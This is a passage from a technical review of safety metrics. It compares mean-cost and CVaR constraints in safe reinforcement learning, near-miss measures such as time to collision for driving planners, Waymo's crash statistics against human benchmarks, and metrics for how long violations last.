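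### Methods built for one metric

Lagrangian methods are designed to limit average harm, since their penalty responds only to the measured average. They apply the same correction to a policy that causes 30 units of harm in every episode and one that causes 600 units in every twentieth episode and none in the rest.

In *WCSAC* (2021), Yang, Simão and colleagues replaced the mean with CVaR. Their algorithm predicts the distribution of future cost and adjusts the penalty according to the CVaR of that prediction. The simplest version assumes a bell curve, for which the CVaR of the worst 5% is the mean plus about 2.06 standard deviations. Method B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.36, so the formula gives about 10, while the true value is 20. For Method C, it gives about 65, while the true value is 60. In a 2023 follow-up, Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve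 may underestimate cost and find that quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape, leads to more cautious behaviour.

The penalty in WCSAC still depends on the algorithm's own predictions. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) point out in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if these predictions underestimate the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and violations follow. Their method instead sets the penalty from the CVaR of completed episodes.

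Sauté, which CRAX combines with PPO, is designed to meet the almost-sure limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining fraction of the cost allowance to what the agent observes. This fraction starts at 1, and each step reduces it by that step's cost divided by the total allowance. Once it drops below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of the task's reward. The agent can therefore take risks while it has allowance to spare and become careful as the allowance runs out, which a policy that can't see its past cost can't do. The paper proves that an infinite penalty would make this equivalent to the almost-sure limit, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues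 attribute to numerical problems in training.

A fourth family treats each violation as a chance of failure. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply an imaginary probability of survival by exp(−λc) at each step, where c is the step's cost and λ sets how harshly violations count. The constraint requires survival to stay above a set level. If we leave out the paper's discounting, a policy's survival score is the average of exp(−λX) over episodes, where X is an episode's total cost. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.82 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.99 for C, so C ranks as the safest method here, although it never wins on CVaR. The survival probability in C's bad episode, which costs 300, is already almost zero. If that episode cost 300,000, C's score would still be 0.99, even though its mean cost would rise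 from 3 to 3,000.

Milosevic and colleagues use a curve called the violation-depth profile to work out when survival and mean cost agree. Let Gₜ be the cost that has built up by step t. The profile is

Ω(b) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{Gₜ ≥ b} ],

or roughly the amount of time that a policy spends with at least b of cost already behind it. The expected discounted cost is (1 − γ) times the area under this curve. Survival comes from the same curve, but with each depth b weighted by exp(−λb), so that deep violations hardly count:

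survival = 1 − λ(1 − γ) ∫ e^(−λb) Ω(b) db.

In general, neither figure determines the other. The exception is a curve that starts at 1/(1 − γ) and falls exponentially, which a single number τ describes. The expected cost is then τ and survival is 1/(1 + λτ), so a limit of d on cost is the same as requiring survival of at least 1/(1 + λd). A curve starts that high only if violations begin almost at once. B and C are far from this case, because most of their episodes have no cost.

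### Scoring a method on another metric

Sootla and colleagues tested mean-based methods against the almost-sure limit, with five seeds and 100 test episodes for each policy. On a pendulum task, the Sauté versions stayed within the limit in every episode, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some. (CPO restricts each policy update to keep the predicted mean cost within the limit.) On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were safe on average because they pursued the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Anyone who always starts from a position where the policy pursues the task gets unsafe behaviour every time, even though the average is within the limit.

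On Safety Gym's tasks, Sauté had a few episodes over the limit, but far fewer than TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which performed the tasks better. Sootla and colleagues also tried to approximate the almost-sure limit with a CVaR constraint on a very small share of outcomes, the worst ones. This constraint failed on a robot arm task. With the Point and Car robots, it came fairly close to Sauté but left a significant number of outliers.

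CRAX provides the opposite test by scoring every method on its mean cost. Sauté met the limit in 25% of cases there, on three of the eight tasks at the first level, two at the second and one at the third. Tomilin and colleagues report that, at the first level, it met the limit on the robot arm and marked-zone tasks and otherwise behaved much like PPO. The change of metric can't explain Sauté's failures. A policy whose cost never exceeds 25 has a mean cost of at most 25, so any Sauté policy that failed on the mean also broke the stricter almost-sure limit it was designed to meet. The likelier causes are the finite penalty and the difficulty of learning these tasks, though nobody has separated the two.

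Tetteh and Fleming test most directly whether a method built for the tail does better on the tail. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is at most 25 on every seed. On four walking and running tasks with a speed limit, WCSAC, which is built for the tail, passed only on HalfCheetah and Ant. SAC-Lagrangian, which is built for the mean, passed only on Ant and Walker2d. On Ant, WCSAC's reward was −683, compared with 2,909 for SAC-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming wrote their own WCSAC code and used a fixed penalty weight, so another version might do better. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that a method will lead on a metric just because its objective includes that metric.

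A mean-based method can also produce a policy with a safe tail if its limit is tight enough. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with limits of 25, 10 and 5 on the mean and judged all the policies against a tail limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian produced a tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10 and on Hopper with a limit of 5. PPO-Lagrangian did so on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. These are single training runs, so they don't show how often this would happen.

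Tetteh and Fleming found nothing that worked on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. They tried 16 configurations of stricter or tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1, including some modelled on Sauté and some that predicted a CVaR for each action. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130.

Survival methods do best on mean cost where the violation-depth profile has the convenient shape. Of the eight Safety Gymnasium tasks that Milosevic and colleagues studied, Ant and HalfCheetah matched this shape most closely. CarButton, where a wheeled robot presses buttons among hazards, was the clearest mismatch. With λ fixed, one of their two methods either exceeded the limit on mean cost on that task or lost most of its reward. The profile gave no clear prediction for PointGoal, where neither method was feasible after a million steps, but one was after three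 million, with a mean cost of 23.3 and a margin of 11.4.

### Published reversals between mean and tail

Few studies report both the mean and the tail for the same policies. An early example is *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), which compares five algorithms on three Safety Gymnasium tasks and a small two-dimensional task of its own. It mainly studies how long violations last during training, but it also reports the final policies' average cost over all episodes and over the worst half (the CVaR), with three seeds per method.

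On the PointGoal task (SafetyPointGoal1), CPO had a lower mean cost than SAC-Lagrangian (42.6 against 57.1) but a higher CVaR, which is the mean cost over the worst half of episodes (85.2 against 83.0). CPO's CVaR is exactly twice its mean cost, so the other half of its episodes had no cost.

The margin is very thin. Eckel and colleagues ran only ten test episodes per seed on this task, so each CVaR is an average over 15 episodes. The difference of 2.2 amounts to 33 unsafe steps in total, and one slightly worse episode for SAC-Lagrangian would have erased it. Neither method stayed within the limit of 25. CPO had the lower mean cost, but it had hardly learned the task, with a reward of −0.4 against 25.7 for SAC-Lagrangian.

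The same study has a better example in the two-dimensional task, with 100 test episodes per seed. The agent has to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest version, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through the forbidden zone on almost the same path every time, with a mean cost of 9.00 and a CVaR of 9.00. CPO had a mean of 8.28 and a CVaR of 12.00. This is the contrast between methods A and B in real data, since TRPO-Lagrangian did the same moderate harm in every episode, while CPO did less on average but more in its worst episodes. The ranking of the two methods also reversed between the mean and CVaR on the second-easiest version. All of these policies exceeded the cost limit, so both reversals are between unsafe policies.

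Newer work has firmer numbers for the original comparison. Tetteh and Fleming tested five methods on PointGoal1 in October 2026, with 100 episodes per training run and three runs per method (four for PPO-Lagrangian):

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | **19** | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | **25.7** | 47 | **110** |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
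| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO again has a lower mean than SAC-Lagrangian but a higher CVaR, this time by 23. Of the five methods, it has by far the lowest mean and the second-worst CVaR. It is also the only one under the limit of 25, so it would win under the usual rule of choosing the feasible method with the best reward, even though it collected about a ninth of the reward that three of the others did. The published averages don't include the spread between runs, and three runs are few, but the direction agrees with the Freiburg result.

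On PointGoal2, a harder version of the task, ranking the methods by mean cost gives the reverse of the order in the worst 10% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest mean cost (55), followed by OQ-SAC (58), a method of Tetteh and Fleming's that penalises predicted CVaR, and PPO-Lagrangian (90). In the worst 10% of episodes, PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest cost (297), followed by OQ-SAC (358) and SAC-Lagrangian (475). The gap between first and last in these episodes is probably real, given standard deviations of 47 to 111 across three seeds, though the small difference in mean cost between SAC-Lagrangian and OQ-SAC is probably noise.

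These are the most striking cases, and a fair estimate of how common reversals are must include the less striking ones. Tetteh and Fleming compare the same three methods on eight tasks. Ranking the methods by CVaR instead of mean cost changes their order on four tasks and the winner on two, PointGoal2 and PointButton1. On PointButton1, the two best CVaRs were 242 and 245, which is practically a tie.

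Hou and colleagues trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, using a cost that combined a small penalty for effort with an occasional large spike. On all five tasks, the method with the lowest mean cost also had the lowest CVaR, though the two metrics ranked some of the other methods differently. Of the 175 policies, 18 (about 10%) had a mean cost within the limit but a CVaR above it. In these data, the choice between mean cost and CVaR matters more for whether a policy passes than for which method comes first.

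### Averages hide catastrophe, and tails are hard to measure

The argument for worst-case metrics starts from harms that nothing can offset, such as a fatal crash, which a hundred safe journeys don't make up for. Sootla and colleagues give the examples of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough, and of a self-driving car that keeps to its lane only on average. The average also hides how concentrated the harm is. On PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, comfortably within the limit, but its CVaR, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, was 204. That is about ten times the overall mean, roughly the highest ratio possible, so practically all the cost came from one episode in ten.

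Averages suit harm that simply adds up, as repair bills do, because a tail measure would lead to unnecessary caution. They are also easier to train on. An algorithm that estimates CVaR from sampled episodes learns only from the worst share, s, of them. Hou and colleagues note that the noise in its updates can grow in proportion to 1/s, so a 5% tail can be 20 times as noisy as the mean.

Caution can even keep an agent from finding the safe solution. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) describe a maze with two routes: a short path where a guard sometimes appears, and a long path that avoids the guard. The short path has a higher reward and, on average, a lower cost. When the guard appeared rarely enough, an agent trained on the mean took the short path, but the risk-averse agent, WCSAC, got stuck and took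 neither. They think WCSAC explored so cautiously that it never corrected its overestimate of the long path's cost.

The hardest problem for worst-case metrics is measurement. Suppose that each test episode has an independent probability p of a violation. The probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this is above 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

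p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero violations in 100 episodes is therefore compatible with a violation rate of 3%, and getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes. If method C's true rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 new episodes without a violation, and it would then look perfect on every metric in this section.

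Clean episodes can also leave a high mean cost undetected. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each can add a cost of 1, an episode with violations could cost as much as 1,000. Without further assumptions, 100 clean episodes are then consistent with an expected cost of about 30, which is over Safety Gym's limit of 25. It takes about 120 clean episodes to show that the mean is at most 25, and about 2,400, or 20 times as many, to show the same for the CVaR of the worst 5%. Real episodes rarely cost either 0 or 1,000, and most policies could pass with less evidence, but the factor of 20 is a reasonable guide to how much more evidence is needed for a claim about the 5% tail.

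Current studies fall far short of that. Tetteh and Fleming average ten tail episodes per policy. Hou and colleagues run 20 episodes per policy, so their worst 5% is a single episode and their CVaR is the maximum. A maximum tends to rise as episodes are added, so two maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of episodes. The same problem arises with repeated attempts to get a harmful answer from a language model. The 3/n bound also applies only to the policy and situations tested.

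A partial remedy is to report a tail measure such as CVaR together with the share of episodes within the limit, because neither can replace the other. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one seed for each. The share of episodes within the limit of 25 was almost the same with four hazards (62%) as with sixteen (63%), but the CVaR was 82 with four and 397 with sixteen.

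## Near misses: counting danger that caused no harm

A near miss is an event that comes within a stated margin of harm without causing any. Driving researchers count near misses because crashes are too rare to show which of two good systems is safer. Suppose one fleet of driverless cars has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles and another has 0.02. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 70 serious crashes across both fleets, which means each fleet would have to drive more than two billion miles.

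Studies of human traffic have the same problem. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) explain in *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* that researchers first tried to identify unsafe situations from recorded accidents, but there were too few to learn much from. Researchers therefore turned to surrogate safety measures, which score how close vehicles came to an accident.

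### Time to collision

The best-known surrogate is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car behind another in the same lane,

TTC = gap / closing speed,

where the closing speed is the speed of the car behind minus the speed of the car in front. If a car at 15 metres per second is 8 metres behind a car at 5 metres per second, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the TTC is 0.8 seconds.

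To count near misses, someone has to choose a threshold. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) presents 300,000 driving scenarios that language models wrote for a simulator. It sets the threshold for a near miss at 1.0 second and for an unsafe event at 0.5 seconds. The car in the example has a near miss if the threshold is 1.0 second, but not if it is 0.5 seconds.

Moving the threshold can also change which planner (the software that chooses a car's path) looks safer. Suppose that over 100 encounters, the TTC falls to 0.8 seconds in 12 with planner P and to 0.4 seconds in 3 with planner Q. In the rest, it stays above 1.0 with both planners. At a threshold of 1.0, P has 12 near misses and Q has 3. At 0.5, P has none and Q still has 3.

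In AgentDrive, an episode with a time to collision (TTC) below 0.5 seconds gets the same "unsafe" label as an episode with a collision. The labels include no category for near misses, so an episode whose lowest TTC was 0.6 seconds can still count as safe.

Small differences in the formula also change the TTC. AgentDrive's version divides the distance between two cars' positions by the closing speed, without subtracting the length of a car. If the positions are the cars' centres, two 5-metre cars whose centres are 10 metres apart have a 5-metre gap between them. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, using the gap gives a TTC of 0.5 seconds, while AgentDrive's formula gives 1.0.

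A fixed threshold also treats slow and fast approaches alike. If the car behind brakes at once with deceleration a, and the car in front keeps its speed, a closing speed of v falls to zero over a distance of v²/(2a). The gap is v × TTC, so braking alone can prevent the collision only if

v ≤ 2a × TTC.

If a car can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared and its time to collision (TTC) is 1 second, braking alone can prevent a crash only at closing speeds up to 12 metres per second. A car closing at 2 metres per second can stop easily, while one closing at 30 will crash unless it swerves or the car in front speeds up. If both avoid a crash, each counts as one near miss.

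TTC has no value when vehicles aren't on a collision course. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has no TTC, however fast they are going. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal studied 199 lane changes on a Californian motorway in which a car moved into the space between two others. In 188 of them, the car was on a collision course with only one of its two new neighbours, so it had no TTC with the other. They used the inverse of TTC instead, which always has a value.

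Outside driving, the formula would work for a robot arm near a person, but some robots are designed to approach people. If a robot hands tools to a worker, every successful handover could count as a near miss unless the definition excluded slow approaches.

### Near misses alone, or near misses and worse

The invented methods A, B and C show a problem with the definition itself. Over 100 episodes each, their counts are:

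| Episodes counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses without a violation | **0** | 60 | 10 |
| Near misses or violations | 100 | 65 | **11** |

If the metric counts only near misses that don't end in a violation, A wins because it always does harm and so has no near misses to count. A method could even improve its score by turning near misses into accidents. Counting near misses and violations together fixes this, and C wins.

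The combined count still treats a near miss the same as a collision. An owner could instead add w to the cost of each near-miss episode. The mean costs per episode are then 2 for A, 1 + 0.6w for B and 3 + 0.1w for C. B has the lowest mean cost when w is below about 1.67, and A has the lowest above that. C has the best combined count but never the lowest mean cost, because its single bad episode has such a high cost. The choice between A and B therefore depends on w, which is hard to set without knowing how often near misses lead to damage.

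### Four driving planners

In the most recent comparison of near misses with collisions, *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (October 2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues introduce FutureRisk, a score for how closely and for how long a car approached danger. They object that a collision rate doesn't distinguish a car that kept a wide margin from one that escaped by a fraction of a second. Combining near misses and collisions in one score doesn't always help. The driving benchmark nuPlan includes the lowest time to collision (TTC) in its score, but sets the whole score to zero after any collision that was the car's fault.

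FutureRisk works from a recording of what happened over four seconds. For each other road user, the model estimates how much time the car would need to stay safe, starting from

required time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + a margin for uncertainty.

A neural network adjusts this estimate to the situation, but can at most halve or double its median. A second part of the network estimates when a critical event will happen. Critical events are collisions and evasive manoeuvres in the hardest 5% for that type of encounter. The risk from one road user, Rⱼ, is roughly the probability that the critical event comes before the required time is over, with a limited correction that the network also learns. The risks combine as

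R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…,

so R is between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of road users. Ten vehicles with a risk of 0.1 each give a total of 0.65. Luo and colleagues therefore compare planners only in scenes with the same traffic.

They tested four planners in simulated clips of one type of accident scenario. AD-MLP uses only the car's own motion, TCP uses one front camera, and UniAD and VAD use cameras all around the car. TCP had 13 usable clips and the others had 15. In each clip, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and the car followed the path its planner predicted.

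TCP was the safest and AD-MLP the second safest by both mean R and collision rate. UniAD was safer than VAD by mean R (0.382 against 0.423), but VAD had the lower collision rate.

AD-MLP's second place is odd, because it gets no information about other vehicles. Perhaps a cautious or simple path helps more on these clips than good perception does. The two metrics agree on the top two planners, but this is weak evidence that either metric identifies the better planner, because the clips are so few and cover only one scenario.

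Luo and colleagues attribute the gap between UniAD and VAD almost entirely to one clip, in which UniAD collided after 0.6 seconds. VAD didn't collide within the four seconds, but its distance from another vehicle fell from 57.8 metres to 3.4, and it was still closing at about 4 metres per second. At that speed, it would have collided in less than a second. Without this clip, VAD's mean R falls to 0.383, almost the same as UniAD's 0.382.

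This calculation removes the clip from VAD's average but not from UniAD's. Removing it from both gives a different result:

| | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean R, all 15 clips | 0.382 | 0.423 |
| R in the disputed clip | 0.962 | 0.975 |
| Mean R, other 14 clips | 0.341 | 0.383 |

The gap in mean R is about 0.04 with or without the disputed clip, because both planners had nearly the same score in it. The clip matters much more for the collision rate, where it adds a collision for UniAD and none for VAD. One collision in 15 clips is 6.7 percentage points, which may be enough to decide which planner has the lower rate.

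VAD's clean result in this clip depends on where the recording stopped, which is the case for using FutureRisk. A fifth second might well have included a collision. But a real planner would have updated its path by then, and the other driver could have reacted. FutureRisk also gives VAD's close approach a slightly higher risk score than UniAD's actual collision, which is hard to accept.

Luo and colleagues also moved a car's path sideways in steps, from a collision to a clearance of six metres. One version of TTC jumped from maximum danger to none between two paths 2 centimetres apart. R changed gradually, by at most 0.019 per step, but its total change was only 0.19, so in this scene its values for a crash and a wide miss were surprisingly similar.

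### Earlier comparisons of driving metrics

Near-miss measures can disagree with one another. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 driving metrics from the past half-century, including some that use only collisions. Pairs of metrics scored 0.650 on average, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

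Some of the disagreement came from using rules outside the conditions they were meant for. Singh and colleagues adapted a United Nations regulation which was written for automated lane keeping below 60 kilometres per hour. Their version classed any car above that speed as unsafe if it had a vehicle in front, which covered a large part of normal traffic on German motorways.

They also used data from closed test tracks, where cars faced situations designed to bring them close to a crash. Five of the seven cars had enough data for a comparison:

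| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | **2.87** |
| Share of moments with TTC below 3 seconds | 3.8% | 15.3% | **20.3%** | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Estimated risk of leaving the safe set (× 10⁻⁵) | 277 | 395 | 809 | **1,636** | 545 |

Bold figures mark the worst car by each measure. Car 7 was the worst by collision rate, Car 5 by TTC, and Car 6 by the third measure, which estimates the chance that a car will leave the range of situations in which it has been safe. Car 1 was the safest by all three measures, though it tied with Car 4 on collisions.

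The most useful comparison for judging near misses is between Car 4, which never collided, and Car 6, which did. Car 4 was below the TTC threshold almost three times as often. That threshold, 3 seconds, is three times AgentDrive's limit for a near miss, so it probably includes many harmless approaches. But Car 4 also did worse on MPrISM, a stricter measure that covers only the next second and assumes the other vehicle does the most dangerous thing it can. By that measure, Car 4 was unsafe in 0.2% of moments and Car 6 in 0.08%.

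Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, tested whether such measures give a warning in time to avoid a crash. They simulated 5,050 motorway trips, of which 50 ended in a crash. For each crash, they calculated the last moment at which the car could have avoided it. A good metric should raise an alarm by then.

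Yan and colleagues compared TTC with MPrISM and with PCM, which assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction while the car takes evasive action. MPrISM had the highest recall, meaning it caught the largest share of dangerous moments. PCM generally had better precision, meaning a larger share of its alarms were correct. They suggest MPrISM for a system that must intervene before a crash and PCM for judging a car's performance in road tests.

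Changing the threshold of each metric trades false alarms against missed danger. In tests of MPrISM, a lower threshold led to fewer false alarms but more missed danger. TTC also accounts for only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, which no threshold can fix. It gave no warning in one simulated crash where another car cut in from the side, and it can also miss a car that hits from behind.

Yan and colleagues count every alarm on a trip without a crash as false because they think near misses are hard to define objectively. This standard is clear, but it lowers a metric's precision when the metric correctly detects a very close call. Their results therefore show which metrics predict simulated crashes, but provide little evidence about which ones measure near misses well.

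### Do near misses predict harm?

The argument for near misses assumes that fewer close encounters lead to fewer accidents. The relationship is

accidents = close encounters × share of close encounters that end in an accident.

Ranking systems by close encounters gives the same order as ranking them by accidents if about the same share of each system's close encounters end in an accident. Suppose one system has 1,000 close encounters and one in 1,000 ends in an accident, while another has 400 and one in 100 ends in an accident. The second system has fewer close encounters but would average four accidents to the first system's one. This could happen if the first system drives closer to other cars but brakes much faster, so comparisons between computers and human drivers seem especially vulnerable to this error.

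In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) found a case where traffic that caused fewer collisions caused more near misses. They tested one planner at simulated junctions where the other drivers had either similar or varied habits. In one scene, the planner's car went straight on while an oncoming vehicle turned right across its path (traffic drove on the left, under Japanese rules). Over 15,000 runs with each kind of traffic, the similar drivers produced fewer collisions than the varied drivers, 100 against 153, but more near misses with a TTC of at most 2 seconds.

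When Nishiyama and colleagues replayed these near misses, they found many in which the planner's car was already giving way to a vehicle that turned without slowing down. In those cases the planner had acted safely, and the low TTC mostly reflected the other driver's behaviour. The cars were also slow, and the planner's car, with a top speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, could stop within 2 metres. At top speed, a TTC of 2 seconds from a stationary obstacle would leave it 4 metres, twice the distance it needed.

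The reversal didn't appear in the other scene, where vehicles crossed at a junction. Varied drivers produced more near misses there and also more collisions, 235 against 23 with similar drivers. In the first scene, the reversal remains even after excluding collisions that the planner probably couldn't have avoided, which leaves 72 with similar drivers and 138 with varied ones. These results compare two kinds of traffic with one planner, so they don't show how often near misses would rank two planners in the wrong order.

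FutureRisk gives further evidence that detecting collisions and grading near misses are different tasks. Given a random simulated recording with a collision and one without, FutureRisk gave the higher score to the one with the collision 79% of the time. The best version of TTC managed 69%, and guessing would give 50%. Among recordings without a collision, FutureRisk's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.276 with the hardest braking or swerving by any vehicle. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.)

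Luo and colleagues then retrained the model without teaching it when critical events happen. The new version detected collisions slightly better, 82% of the time, but the correlation among collision-free recordings fell to 0.082. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for minimum safe distances, was barely better than guessing at detecting collisions (53%), but its correlation with evasive manoeuvres (0.363) was higher than FutureRisk's. A researcher who chooses a near-miss metric by how well it detects collisions may therefore get one that measures near misses badly.

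These tests are also easier than predicting future harm, because FutureRisk scores a recording that already includes any collision. A stronger test would count near misses for several fleets in one period and compare them with crash records from the next. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal note that researchers have linked surrogate measures to accident rates, but they call the relationship complex. The collisions in the comparisons above come from simulators and test tracks, except for a real roundabout crash that Yan and colleagues used as a demonstration. These comparisons support using near misses to find situations that engineers should examine, but they are much weaker support for declaring one of two systems safer because it had fewer near misses.

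### Driverless fleets and the severity of crashes

One driverless fleet has now driven far enough for comparisons that use actual crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
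| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo does better than the human benchmark at every severity level, so the choice of level doesn't change the winner. The advantage is larger for serious injuries, but this estimate is based on very few events, since Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate over this distance.

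The estimate has also risen with mileage. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer serious injuries at 56 million miles. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles and, in a June update, 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82% since the first of these company updates. At the present benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes in 56 million miles, so one crash could move the early figure by about eight percentage points. The rise may be due as much to chance as to better driving.

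An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a smaller advantage for crashes overall. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Combined with Waymo's figures of 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries, this is only weak evidence that the advantage grows with severity, because the studies cover different miles and use different benchmarks. The human rate for all crashes in the IIHS study (4.06) is hardly higher than the human rate for injury crashes alone in Waymo's (3.77).

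The results by city differ even more. The IIHS figures below come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), and the injury figures from Waymo:

| City | Reduction in crashes overall (IIHS) | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | **76%** | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 35% | **90%** |

San Francisco has the smallest advantage in the first column and the largest in the second, probably in part because of the human benchmark. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo is therefore safer in Phoenix when judged by its injury rate alone, but safer in San Francisco when judged by its advantage over human drivers.

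Reporting rules also affect the comparison. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while most human crash data come from police reports. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without the adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so this choice explains part of the difference between severity levels.

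Minor contacts are even harder to compare. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported between vehicles or involving its vehicle alone, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo says it can't yet estimate a reliable human benchmark for these collisions.

TTC is also best suited to one type of crash, in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another. Waymo had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than the benchmark, but 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A comparison by TTC alone would therefore concentrate on the situations in which Waymo's advantage is smallest.

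Waymo calculates these reductions itself, though from crash reports that outsiders can check. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the IIHS considers Waymo's data promising but narrow. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. A fleet with fewer injuries but more expensive repairs could still cost an insurer more to cover.

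## Recovery time and the length of violations

A collision is over in an instant, but other violations last, and a metric can also score how long they last. Papers use the word "recovery" for three different events:

- An agent leaves an unsafe state within an episode.
- A training run brings its cost back under the limit after going over it.
- A system in use returns to its usual behaviour after a fault or a change in its surroundings.

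Recovery happens on very different time scales. A robot that needs 300 steps to leave a forbidden zone is slow, while a training run that gets back under its limit within 60,000 steps is fast. A method can do well on one kind of recovery and badly on another.

### The longest unsafe run

The longest run of unsafe steps is 2 for method A, 1 for method B and 300 for method C. B wins, even though its one unsafe step has a cost of 20 and A's two have a total cost of 2. Like a count of unsafe steps, this measure suits harm that grows with time.

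Eckel and colleagues turned this idea into a metric for training, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They argue that a long stay in an unsafe state does more harm than a few brief visits and also teaches the agent less about where the safe region ends. An algorithm collects its training episodes in batches, and each batch gets the score

maxᵢ (Lᵢ / Tᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the longest unsafe run in episode i and Tᵢ is the number of steps in that episode. EMCC is the average score over batches.

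If each invented method's 100 episodes formed one batch, the scores would be 0.002 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.3 for C. With one episode per batch, they would be 0.002, 0.00005 and 0.003. The order is the same, but C goes from 150 times as bad as A to 1.5 times as bad. EMCC scores are therefore comparable only between algorithms with the same batch size.

Eckel and colleagues found that CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate but different EMCC scores on Circle2D-3, one version of their two-dimensional task. One of the methods therefore had longer unsafe runs in its worst episodes, which the cost rate doesn't measure.

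TRPO-Lagrangian shows the opposite problem, with good EMCC scores late in training on tasks where its final policy broke the cost limit. This can happen because EMCC ignores how often violations occur. A policy with 60 separate unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode has a cost of 60, well over Safety Gym's limit of 25, but an EMCC score of 0.001. A policy with a single run of 25 unsafe steps is within the limit but scores worse, at 0.025.

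A single safe step can also split a run in two. If method C's agent left the unsafe zone for one step halfway through its bad episode, its longest run would fall from 300 steps to 150, but the harm would be almost the same.

### Getting back under the limit during training

The most detailed results on recovery during training come from CSPO, the algorithm that adds a correction to a Lagrangian method whenever cost exceeds the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty gradually, so the penalty lags behind the cost, and the cost tends to swing above and below the limit.

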